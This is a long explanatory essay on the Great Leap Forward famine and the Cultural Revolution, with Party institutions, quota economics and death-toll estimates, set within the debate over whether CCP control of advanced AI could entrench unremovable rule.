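# Mao-era catastrophes as evidence of extreme risk under Chinese Communist Party rule, and what AI could change

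## What is the argument from the Mao era, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Chinese Communist Party has governed mainland China since 1949. Mao Zedong led the Party until he died in 1976, and two of his policies ended in mass death. The Great Leap Forward, a campaign from 1958 to 1960 to rapidly industrialise and collectivise the country, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against officials of his own Party and people he classed as enemies, lasted until his death and killed between several hundred thousand and two million people. The leaders who followed him adopted rules and habits meant to prevent any one person from holding so much power again. Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012, has set several of them aside.

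Historians have studied these events for decades. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have cited them as evidence of what could happen if China's leadership controlled transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work that people now do, including administration, policing and fighting.

### The argument in five claims

People usually make this argument in pieces, mentioning the famine in one place and warning about surveillance in another. The full argument has five steps.

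1. Party rule produced two catastrophes, the Great Famine and the Cultural Revolution.
2. Unchecked power joined to ideology caused them. Nobody could overrule Mao, and his doctrine gave him and his followers reasons to press on when the harm was plain.
3. The limits that the Party built after Mao lowered the risk of a repetition. They included fixed terms of office, joint decisions among the top leaders, and an economy that no longer ran on orders from above.
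4. Those limits can go. The Party set them for itself, and its leaders can undo them.
5. Advanced AI would make their removal easier, or would make the result permanent.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the conclusion depends a good deal on which. Someone who thinks China starved in 1959 because it was very poor and its planners were inexperienced accepts that the famine happened under Party rule but has little reason to fear the end of term limits, since a middle-income country that can import grain is unlikely to starve whoever leads it. Someone who credits private farming, and not the rules on leaders, with ending famine will reach much the same view. The claim about AI could be true even without this history, because a technology that made a ruler impossible to remove would be alarming anywhere. The Mao era adds a record of what one ruler did when he was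 nearly impossible to remove.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known statement of the AI part of the argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race to build it "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest for readers in the effective altruism movement, gives the political reasoning that if China built superintelligence first, a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world might follow. People in these debates call such an outcome lock-in, meaning that nobody can displace a ruler or a set of values any longer.

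Heads of AI companies and their investors say similar things. The essayist Arjun Panickssery, who disagrees with them, collected some of their statements in *China Derangement Syndrome*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned of a future in which hostile nations or movements "use AI to cement and expand their power". Another passage in the collection mentions *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the possibility that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", which is almost word for word the fifth claim.

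Panickssery also distinguished three fears that people tend to group under the word "race". An AI-equipped China might overthrow Western governments, become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or fortify its own regime so well that nobody could remove it. The argument from the Mao era depends only on the third, because the victims of both catastrophes were Chinese and the checks in question are inside China.

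*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the clearest link to Mao himself. The essay treats fanaticism as a long-term danger in a world with superintelligent AI and defines it by three traits: certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including Mao's regime. The count covers intentional killing, so it offers little evidence about the famine, the larger of Mao's two disasters. Some participants in forum discussions also worry that a second Cultural Revolution could coincide with the change to an economy run by AI.

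### Who disputes it

The objections strike at different claims, and some of them miss all five.

- The Party has changed. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, granted that it had committed far larger crimes against its own people within living memory, but called it "a very different organization than it was at its worst".
- The Great Leap Forward was a mistake made with good intentions, some forum participants say, and so is weak evidence of future abuse; others answer that a government that has done great harm by accident may do so again.
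- Several people who replied to Tomás B. doubted that American control would be any safer, since whoever commanded such a system could ignore a democracy's checks as easily as a dictatorship's.
- *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post of June 2026, holds that a Party so intent on keeping power may be keener than Washington to stop an AI that escapes human control.
- Some writers expect an AI planner to avoid economic blunders on the scale of the Great Leap Forward.
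- Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, reject the premise of a Chinese lead, because weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation hold the economy back.
- Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, finds no basis for the fear that an AI-equipped China would overthrow Western governments.
- Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the talk of a race to the technology companies that gain from it, and notes that the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation.

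The objections about Chinese economic weakness and Andreessen's motive matter less here than the first two. China's leaders could use AI on their own officials, soldiers and citizens without leading the world in AI, as long as their systems were good enough for the job. Andreessen's interest is a good reason to distrust his summary of the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the Party's limits still hold. The first two objections could defeat parts of the argument itself. The fourth claim fails if the Party has changed in ways that a leader cannot reverse, and half of the second claim fails if the famine came from error alone.

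*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes a less sweeping claim than its headline count suggests. It says that no single factor fully explains any atrocity, and it lists instability, inequality and competition for power as other causes. It still describes fanaticism as plausibly necessary for the Cultural Revolution.

### How the Party stands above the state

China has the institutions of an ordinary state, including a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet (the State Council, led by the premier), ministries, courts and provincial governors. The Party has a parallel structure that outranks them all. Every ministry and province has a Party committee, and a province's Party secretary is senior to its governor. The army swears loyalty to the Party. Since 2018 the first article of the state constitution has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of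 the Chinese system.

No court, parliament or electorate can overrule the Party's leader. Any working limit on him has to come from inside the Party or from practical constraints, such as the need for economic growth and obedient soldiers.

On paper, authority within the Party comes from the bottom up. A national congress of more than 2,000 delegates meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and about 170 alternates, who attend its meetings but cannot vote. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, which has about two dozen members. It also elects the Politburo Standing Committee, whose members (currently seven) run the Party from day to day, and the general secretary, who heads the Party. In practice, senior leaders settle the lists of names beforehand, so they largely choose the people who elect them.

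The Central Committee holds full meetings, called plenums, about once a year. The October 2026 plenum is a fair example of how they work. According to *20th CPC Central Committee starts fifth plenary session* (2026), a report on the opening day by the state news agency Xinhua, the Politburo set the agenda in July and decided in September to submit a draft on Party discipline. Xi presented the Politburo's work report and explained the draft. By the fourth day, the Central Committee had adopted the resolution. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026) reported that the meeting also endorsed earlier decisions to expel 33 people, including a former Politburo member. Only 279 members and alternates attended, down from 315 a year earlier. The Central Committee has the formal power to dismiss a general secretary, and it dismissed Zhao Ziyang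 in June 1989, but the retired Deng-era elders had already decided to remove him.

The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. On paper there are two commissions, one of the Party and one of the state, but they have the same members, normally seven. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 the only active members were Xi, who chairs the commission, and General Zhang Shengmin.

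### General secretary and president

Foreign newspapers usually call Xi China's president. Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026) calls him general secretary, the Party post that carries the power. The general secretary heads the Party. The president is the head of state, who receives ambassadors, signs laws and makes state visits. A third post, chairman of the Central Military Commission, commands the troops. Since 1993 one man has usually held all three, except during handovers, which is why outsiders confuse them.

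The careers of earlier leaders show how little power the state post gives by itself. Mao was chairman of the Party (a title abolished in 1982) and, until 1959, also head of state. He then handed the state post to Liu Shaoqi and kept the Party one. In 1966 he turned the Cultural Revolution on Liu, whose presidency did not protect him and who died in custody in 1969. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful man in China through the 1980s, chaired the Central Military Commission but was neither the Party's formal head nor president.

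The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, but no written rule set the same limit for the general secretary or the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Only custom limited how long someone could hold those two posts. When the legislature abolished the presidential limit in 2018, the change affected only the weakest of Xi's three posts.

### Tail risk and the million-death threshold

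A tail risk is an outcome that is unlikely but so harmful that it matters anyway. The name comes from the tails, or far ends, of a probability distribution. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a tail risk in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Here the term refers more narrowly to a leadership policy that causes a million or more deaths.

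Even a small yearly chance of catastrophe can deserve attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a policy that kills ten million people is one in 200 each year. Most decades would pass without such a disaster, but the expected toll would be 10,000,000 ÷ 200, or 50,000 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one disaster over 50 years would be 1 − (199/200)^50, or about 22 per cent. Because the risk adds up over time, people worry about a regime that nobody can remove. The yearly risk would continue for as long as the regime lasted, even after a first disaster.

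The definition counts excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had normal mortality continued, regardless of intent. A famine that the leadership caused by error therefore counts in the same way as a massacre. The threshold of a million deaths is partly a matter of convenience. Any serious estimate puts the Great Famine far above it, while estimates for the Cultural Revolution fall on both sides. The land reform of around 1950, in which villagers and Party work teams killed landlords, may also pass the threshold on the higher estimates, although people who make the argument seldom mention it.

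The threshold also excludes much repression, including the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 and the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. These are grave wrongs and evidence about the kind of government China has, but a state can commit such wrongs for decades without coming near a disaster on Mao's scale.

### Timeline

- 1949: Mao proclaims the People's Republic of China on 1 October.
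- 1958–1961: The Party launches the Great Leap Forward; famine follows from 1959.
- 1966: Mao launches the Cultural Revolution.
- 1976: Mao dies in September, and within a month his successors arrest his wife and three of her radical allies.
- 1978: A December plenum turns the Party from class struggle to economic development, and Deng Xiaoping becomes the dominant leader.
- 1982: A new state constitution limits the president to two consecutive terms.
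- 2012: Xi Jinping becomes general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission; the presidency follows in March 2013.
- 2018: The National People's Congress abolishes the presidential term limit.
- 2022: Xi begins a third term as general secretary.
- 2027: The 21st Party congress is due in Beijing in the second half of the year, and observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term.

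## How did the Great Leap Forward turn into a famine?

The famine took about two years to build. Early in 1958 Mao silenced the colleagues who wanted slower growth. Over the following months the Party moved tens of millions of farmers into industry, and local officials sent Beijing invented harvest figures. In autumn 1959 the state collected more grain than it had the year before, from a much smaller crop, and most of the deaths came in the months that followed. At several points someone had the authority or the knowledge to stop the process.

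### The planners give way

In 1956 Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, who oversaw economic planning, opposed "rash advance", their term for investing faster than the country's supplies allowed, and got some of the targets lowered. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) places the turning point in November 1957, when Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. At conferences in Nanning, Chengdu and Wuhan in 1958, he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun for "rightist conservatism" until both confessed to error. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, a loud supporter of the new line, was promoted to the Politburo.

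Stopping at this point would have done the least harm, because nobody had yet left the fields. The other leaders outnumbered Mao, and some of them had restrained him two years earlier. In 1958 they supported him, and provincial officials could see which opinions ended careers. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) adds that Mao cut the meetings of the Standing Committee, whose seven or so members took nearly all the decisions about grain, from twice a week to six times a year. The Anti-Rightist campaign of 1957, a purge of people who had criticised the Party, had also sent many statisticians and demographers away for re-education, leaving fewer people in government who could check harvest figures.

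### Communes, kitchens and furnaces

Until 1958 most farmers belonged to cooperatives of 20 to 200 households, which they had a formal right to leave. That year the Party merged the cooperatives into about 24,000 communes and made membership compulsory. *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019) gives an average of 5,000 households per commune. Commune officials stored the harvest and served free meals in communal kitchens. The government, which had already closed the private markets, banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. In a bad year, families could no longer eat their own reserves, buy food or leave, so they depended on the communal kitchens, whose supply depended on how much grain the state left behind.

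The Leap's other main aim was to make more steel, and in August 1958 the leadership set a target of 10.7 million tonnes for the year, twice the output of 1957. Villagers built small furnaces and melted down pots and tools, but much of the metal was useless. About 41 million farm workers, a fifth of the agricultural labour force, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million went to rural iron, steel and other heavy industry, and 16 million moved to the cities. The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959.

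An, Li and Yang, in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, attribute the disaster to planners who expected collectivisation to raise yields quickly, and so took labour and land away from farming before any gain had arrived. They argue that the planners also took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work properly, which cut the next crop as well. Zhou and Chen had run the planning system and might have objected, but by then they had recanted.

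### Harvests on paper

In the summer of 1958, communes competed to announce record yields, a practice called "launching sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed 2,015 jin of wheat per mu, or about 15 tonnes a hectare. By 22 September the record claim for wheat, from Qinghai, was more than four times as high. On 5 September Guangdong claimed 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 450 tonnes a hectare. The actual average grain yield that year was about 1.6 tonnes a hectare, according to the government's later corrected figures.

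Whole provinces exaggerated in the same way. Fan and colleagues compared the 1958 reports of 22 provinces with later corrections and found that all 22 had overstated their crops.

| Province | Reported output, 1958 (million tonnes) | Corrected output | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
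| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Leaders in Beijing knew that some of the reported harvest was exaggerated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, told Mao that after allowing for exaggeration the harvest would be about 425 million tonnes, and 375 million at worst; the actual harvest was about 200 million. By then Mao and his senior colleagues were worrying about what to do with the expected surplus. Mao proposed sowing less grain, and officials carried out the proposal in 1959.

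Social scientists use the term information distortion for false reports that officials send up a hierarchy because their superiors reward good news. A government can usually catch these by checking other sources, but the Leap had left no reliable ones. Private markets were closed, so rising prices could not signal scarcity. Newspapers printed the inflated harvest claims known as sputniks. Leaders toured the provinces, but local officials staged what they saw. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and relied on local bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial bureau chiefs to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

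Ambition was an obvious motive, but an often-cited estimate of its effect is no longer safe to rely on. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the Central Committee with provinces run by alternates, who stood to gain more from promotion, and attributed 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate to political rank. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article, which the journal had published, might contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable.

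Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, revisited the question by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in grain procurement near the line was three times the difference between all alternates and all full members. Kung was also one of the two scholars behind the earlier work, so this is hardly an independent check. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, studied the targets instead. Beijing had assigned unrealistic grain yields to counties by location, so neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary could have very different targets. The higher targets led to excessive procurement and then to famine. This finding doesn't depend on guessing officials' motives, and it suggests that pressure from above mattered at least as much as careerism below.

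### Lushan

In the first half of 1959 Mao reined in some of the communes' excesses. In July he gathered the leadership at Lushan, a mountain resort in southern China, in part to consolidate those corrections. There Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote him a letter criticising the campaign's radicalism and the widespread false reports of high yields. Mao had the letter printed and circulated, then denounced Peng in front of the other leaders. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng. Lin Biao, a marshal loyal to Mao, replaced him, and a drive against "right opportunists" spread down through the Party.

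Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only high-level leader recorded as raising the possibility of famine. They think that if other leaders had believed him, the state could have taken less grain that year and fewer people would have died. Fan and colleagues point out that his letter doesn't mention famine. Both accounts can be right, since Peng also spoke in the discussions at Lushan. But he mainly attacked false figures and reckless policy, and he did not present proof of mass starvation there.

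The failure was worse because the leaders still had time to lower the quotas. Their meeting opened at the beginning of July 1959, about three months before the state collected grain in October and November, and closed in the middle of August. Fan and colleagues mistakenly date the meeting to November, which would have left no time.

Instead, the drive resumed. Local officials saw what had happened to a marshal of the army and went on reporting large harvests while the crop shrank and people began to die. Truthful reports were unlikely to be believed anyway, because village leaders had often under-reported their crops in earlier years, to protect their neighbours or to keep some grain, and the government had run campaigns against the practice. When officials did report low figures, Mao and his followers took them as evidence of hoarding or lax enforcement.

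China's leaders could have learned from the Soviet Union, where collectivisation and heavy grain seizures had caused a famine in 1932 and 1933 that killed several million people. In 1957 Mao had warned Party members against "Stalin's mistake", by which he meant taking too much grain and turning the peasants against their government.

### The quotas of autumn 1959

Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959, while procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain to the state under quotas it set, rose from 52 million tonnes in 1958 to 64 million.

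According to Meng and colleagues, officials set delivery quotas at the start of the year based on the last harvest they had verified. Verification often took more than a year, so in practice they used a harvest two or more years old. Fan and colleagues describe a change in 1958, after which officials based quotas on estimates of the coming crop, so local exaggeration could directly inflate them. On either account, quotas had little to do with what was growing in the field, so deliveries could rise while the crop fell.

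The state also meant its quotas to collect nearly everything a district grew beyond what it needed for food and seed, so fertile districts gave up a larger share of their crops than poor ones.

To see the combined effect of the two features, suppose that two villages have the same population and each person needs 200 kg of grain a year.

| Kilograms per head | Village A | Village B |
| --- | --- | --- |
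| Expected harvest | 300 | 500 |
| Quota | 80 | 250 |
| Left in a normal year | 220 | 250 |
| Harvest after a fall of one fifth | 240 | 400 |
| Left if the quota stays the same | 160 | 150 |

The richer village, B, eats better than A in a normal year but worse after harvests fall by one fifth, even though its harvest is still much larger and the average harvest of 320 kg would feed everyone. B loses 100 kg a head and A loses 60 kg, and this 40 kg difference is more than the 30 kg advantage B had in a normal year. If the quotas had been adjusted to the actual harvest, A would have owed 40 kg and B 200 kg. Both villages would have kept 200 kg, and the state would still have collected 240 kg of the 330 kg it demanded.

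Meng and colleagues calculated that rural people in 19 of China's 24 provinces kept an average of about 2,329 calories of grain per person per day from the 1959 harvest after the state took its share. They estimated that preventing mass death required an average of 804 calories, and that heavy labour and healthy children required 1,871. The 804 figure may be too low for people to survive on for long, but the average kept exceeded the higher figure too. The countryside as a whole therefore had enough food, so the deaths must have come from very unequal shares.

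Next they looked at where people died. Official harvest figures from the Leap are suspect, so they estimated each province's crop from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relation between those things and output in normal years. They then related the crop to deaths in the following year:

ln(deaths next year) = α · ln(grain) + β · ln(grain) · F + controls

F equals one for the harvests of 1958 to 1960 and zero for other years. The controls include total and urban population, so α and β in effect describe grain per head. In ordinary years a larger crop made no detectable difference to deaths (α was −0.007). In the famine years α + β was 0.14, so a province with 10 per cent more grain per head had between 1 and 1.5 per cent *more* deaths. If a bad harvest alone had caused the famine, the least productive provinces should have fared worst. The link between more grain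 and more deaths appeared after the 1958 and 1959 harvests and disappeared after the 1960 harvest. By then the government had started to respond.

The same pattern appeared across 511 counties. Where climate and soil favoured grain, unusually few people born around the famine were still alive at the 1990 census. Greater zeal for the Leap does not seem to explain this, because the productive provinces were if anything less zealous, judging by the size of the 1957 purge and how many people ate in communal kitchens.

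Finally, they estimated how far the harvest fell short of what planners would have projected, and measured how deaths rose with that shortfall. They concluded that inflexible quotas, which were heaviest on productive land, accounted for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. By that estimate, most of the deaths came from other causes or from a combination of causes.

The study's provincial sample omits Sichuan, the most populous province and one of the worst hit, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it covers about 87 per cent of famine deaths. Kasahara and Li, who had actual death rates for counties, object that the main tests of the quota mechanism did not control for lasting differences between provinces. They add that the number of survivors born in a given year also depends on how many babies people had, and does not measure deaths among adults and the old. Still, their own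 county figures support the general idea, since they found that quotas were more rigid, and fell more heavily on productive land, during the Leap than in other years.

Fan and colleagues accept that the quotas were rigid in 1959 and 1960 but deny that the system was rigid by nature. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, Beijing cut Hubei province's deliveries from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent it another 0.45 million. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose output fell also tended to deliver less. If central planners can't adjust quotas to harvests at all, the remedy is to abolish the quotas, and the leader's character is secondary. If planners adjusted them in 1954 but not in 1959, something about the politics of the Leap stopped the adjustments. Meng and colleagues also have a point that the system was slow and clumsy, since the flood relief of 1954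 reached the stricken provinces but not in proportion to their losses. It seems that the system already had little slack and the Leap removed the information it needed.

### Exporting grain during a famine

China exported about 2.1 million tonnes of grain in 1957 and nearly 4.2 million in 1959, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. The government wanted foreign currency to buy industrial equipment and repay Soviet loans. At 200 kg per person, the 1959 exports would have fed almost 21 million people for a year. In 1960, the year with the most deaths, China exported another 2.7 million tonnes.

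Kasahara and Li measured how much the export drive contributed to the famine. Counties grew different mixtures of crops, and world prices affected how much of each crop China exported, so the drive affected some counties more than others. Death rates rose more in counties that specialised in the exported crops, especially those far from a railway or with few Party members. Kasahara and Li think that provincial governments could confirm shortages more easily in counties with a railway or more Party members, and so adjusted their demands there. They then estimated how much lower excess deaths in 1960 would have been if one factor at a time had stayed as it was in 1957.

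| Held at its 1957 level | Reduction in excess deaths in 1960 |
| --- | --- |
| Share of the crop that the state took | 61% |
| Farm output | 45% |
| Rules for setting quotas | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap. Exports, for example, were one reason the state took a larger share. The small figure for weather counts against the government's explanation at the time, which blamed natural disasters. The largest effects came from things the leadership decided or could have changed, and Beijing could have halted exports simply by ordering it.

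### What Beijing knew

No complete record exists of what Mao had learned about the famine by the spring of 1960, so Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from how the government handled grain. Beijing decided how much grain moved between provinces. Officials within each province decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages, and after 1958 they could do so without telling the capital. If Beijing knew of famine in a province, we would expect it to have taken less grain out.

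Fan and colleagues compared the grain Beijing took from each province, and the grain provinces sold back to villages, with the severity of the famine from 1954 to 1966. In 1954, Beijing took about 0.28 tonnes less from a province for every tonne its output fell below the usual level. It made no such reduction in 1959 and 1960, and by some measures took more from the provinces that were suffering most. It began reducing again in 1961. Provincial officials acted sooner, selling an extra 0.15 tonnes back to villages for each tonne of lost output in 1959 and 0.11 in 1960. Their granaries also emptied faster where the famine was worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew of the disaster about two years before Beijing did.

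The conclusion holds only if Beijing would have acted had it known. The paper argues that it would have, because the peasants were the base of Mao's power and he reversed course once he understood. Someone who believes that Mao put industry ahead of peasant lives could read the same figures as evidence of indifference. The paper also reports that a few local officials did tell Beijing of grain shortages in 1959. Beijing took the easy course of asking them to find a solution and, some months later, accepting their assurances that the problem was under control.

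Provincial leaders were at fault on either reading. They knew enough to release grain quietly, but telling Beijing the truth meant admitting that their earlier reports were false. In 1960, granaries across the country held 16.5 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed about 80 million people for a year at 200 kg each, though the cities depended on part of it. Personal connections may have helped some places. Kung and Zhou (2020) argue that senior leaders' compassion for people from their home areas partly determined how severe the famine was in different places.

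### Xinyang and the retreat

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders persecuted peasants who resisted the quotas, stopped refugees from leaving and did all they could to hide what was happening. Fan and colleagues date the report that finally reached Mao to 24 October 1960, six months after the worst of the famine there had ended. Mao then told colleagues to investigate in the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report to him, presumably because he no longer trusted official channels. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months of early 1961 in his native Hunan and became convinced that the harvest figures were false and the famine was widespread.

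Meng and colleagues date the first systematic measures against the famine to the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. The government sent recent migrants back to the villages to farm, cut urban rations, and allowed families to cook at home and plant sweet potatoes for themselves. It sometimes ignored black-market trade in food. In 1961 it released grain reserves to the countryside and bought 5.8 million tonnes of grain abroad, up from 66,000 the year before.

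By the figures Fan and colleagues use, famine deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, even though rural people had less grain on average in 1961 than in 1959 or 1960. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the government could have prevented many of the earlier deaths with the food it had. By 1961 the weakest people had already died and families could grow and trade food again, which may also have reduced deaths.

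Farm output recovered gradually over the next few years. The state never again took such a large share of the crop, and the procurement rate fell from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. Some localities tried private household farming in these years, but it became a lasting safeguard only after Mao's death. At a conference of seven thousand officials in early 1962, Mao faced more criticism from Party members than ever before, and for a time Liu largely ran the country.

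### How many people died

Published estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over how many deaths the official records missed and how many people would have died without the famine.

The simplest way to estimate the death toll is from the household registers. According to official statistics, the death rate rose from 11.98 per thousand in 1958 to 25.43 in 1960. In a population of about 660 million, that increase of 13.45 per thousand means nearly 9 million extra deaths in 1960 alone. Fan and colleagues took the average death rate from 1955 to 1957 as normal and calculated 4.08, 10.12 and 2.12 million extra deaths for 1959, 1960 and 1961. The total, 16.3 million, is almost exactly the bottom of the range, the 16.5 million that the American demographer Ansley Coale published in 1981, before much better data became available.

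Registers miss deaths, particularly of babies, and they probably missed more in a famine, when a family that kept quiet about a death could go on drawing the dead person's ration. Demographers therefore turned to the censuses of 1953, 1964 and 1982. Few people entered or left China in those years, so the arithmetic is simple:

deaths, 1953 to 1964 = population in 1953 + births − population in 1964

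The births come from a large 1982 survey that asked women about every child they had borne. The resulting total for deaths doesn't depend on the registers and is well above the registered total. Demographers then have to decide how the missing deaths were spread over the years, and subtract the deaths they would expect in normal times. Using such methods, Coale raised his estimate to 27 million in 1984. Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated about 30 million the same year, and Judith Banister reached a similar figure in 1987.

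The estimated number of excess deaths depends considerably on the death rate assumed to be normal. For a population of 650 million over three years, raising that rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by about two million. Chinese mortality had been falling quickly before the Leap, and people disagree about whether it would have kept falling.

Higher estimates rest mostly on local documents. The historian Cao Shuji added up figures from county histories to reach 32.5 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million in *Tombstone* (2008). In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter used provincial Party archives, where he found reports with larger numbers than the county histories, to argue for at least 45 million. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter had assumed a normal death rate of about ten per thousand, which is very low for a country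 as poor as China was then. The archives are valuable evidence of what officials told one another, but they are patchy, so any national total drawn from them involves a lot of extrapolation. Estimates near 30 million have the broadest support among demographers.

A few writers give far lower death tolls. Sun Jingxian, a Chinese mathematician, puts the toll at 3.66 million, and Yang Songlin at between 2.6 and 4 million. Sun's main argument is that much of the apparent loss of life is a registration error, because tens of millions of people moved to the cities and back during these years and clerks counted some twice and missed others. The Indian economist Utsa Patnaik, whose figure is about 11 million, notes that China's death rate in 1960 was close to India's that year. She argues that the higher estimates include babies who were never born.

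Demographers have fairly good answers to doubts about the death toll. Errors in the registers don't affect the census, because enumerators count people wherever they are living. In the 1990 census, Meng and colleagues found too few people born between 1954 and 1958. A fall in births doesn't explain this gap, since those people were born before the famine began. A 1988 survey, which also didn't rely on the registers, asked some 460,000 women which of their children had died. Fan and colleagues got much the same results when they used it to measure the famine. India's death rate is the wrong baseline, because China's own rate before the famine was less than half its 1960 rate. Death rates also varied widely between provinces. In 1960 the rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 18.4 in neighbouring Jiangsu.

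The main studies count deaths and missing births separately. Kasahara and Li cite 16.5 to 30 million deaths, plus 30 to 33 million lost or postponed births.

The Party restricted reports of the famine while it was happening and minimised the deaths afterwards, but an official Party history published in 2011 acknowledged that China's population fell by ten million in 1960. Even the lowest revisionist estimate of the death toll, 2.6 million, is more than twice the threshold for a tail risk.

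## What happened in the Cultural Revolution, and who did the killing?

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 against a Party leadership that had retreated from his Great Leap Forward. Most of the deaths came after the period best remembered outside China, the opening months in which teenage Red Guards humiliated and beat their teachers. Soldiers, militia and newly installed local authorities killed more than three times as many people as the rebels did, usually after the new authorities had taken control.

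### Why Mao attacked the Party, and how he got round it

By 1962 Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping were managing the recovery from the famine, and Mao disliked some of the measures they tolerated, such as household farming. He began to warn of "revisionism", by which he meant a Communist party giving up the revolution while keeping its name, as he believed the Soviet party had done. He also had reason to worry about himself, since Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin's death, and Khrushchev's own colleagues voted him out of office in 1964. Mao later told the American journalist Edgar Snow that he had decided in January 1965 that Liu had to go.

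A leader would ordinarily remove a colleague through the Party's committees, but many committee members owed their careers to Liu and Deng, so Mao relied first on the army. He chaired the Central Military Commission, and Lin Biao, his defence minister since the Lushan meeting of 1959, had made devotion to Mao the core of military training. In 1964 the army compiled *Quotations from Chairman Mao*, the "Little Red Book", for its soldiers, and within a few years printers had produced hundreds of millions of copies. This personality cult made it very hard to oppose Mao openly, and even people who resisted his policies had to quote him.

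Mao secured the capital before he appealed to the public. In May 1966 the Politburo, in a meeting chaired by Liu Shaoqi, condemned the Party chief of Beijing, the army's chief of staff, the head of propaganda and the head of the leadership's central office. It also issued the notice of 16 May, which warned that enemies had crept into the Party, the government and the army. AsiaNews' *The Cultural Revolution (Timeline)* dates the start of the campaign from this notice.

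### The Red Guards

Students began to denounce their teachers and university heads in late May. Liu and Deng sent teams of officials to the campuses to keep the protests under Party control, but Mao had the teams withdrawn. At a plenum in August he wrote a wall poster titled "Bombard the Headquarters", which the other leaders understood as an attack on Liu. Liu fell from second to eighth place in the leadership, and Lin Biao took over as Mao's deputy.

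On the day Mao wrote the poster, students at a Beijing girls' school beat to death Bian Zhongyun, a fifty-year-old deputy head. She was the first educator in the city whom students beat to death during the campaign, according to The China Project's *Mao's Cultural Revolution turns deadly* (2023). By the leadership's own figures, Red Guards killed 1,772 people in Beijing in what became known as Red August. For *Student Attacks Against Teachers* (2001), Wang interviewed hundreds of teachers and students from 96 schools and found that students had killed 27 educators. Others killed themselves after being tortured.

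The students could do this because the leadership kept the army and police from stopping them. On 21 August the Party centre circulated an order from the General Staff and General Political Department of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *Regulations Forbidding the Use of Military Force* (1966) barred the PLA from suppressing the student movement. The police received a similar order the next day. Mao reviewed millions of Red Guards at rallies in Tiananmen Square that autumn.

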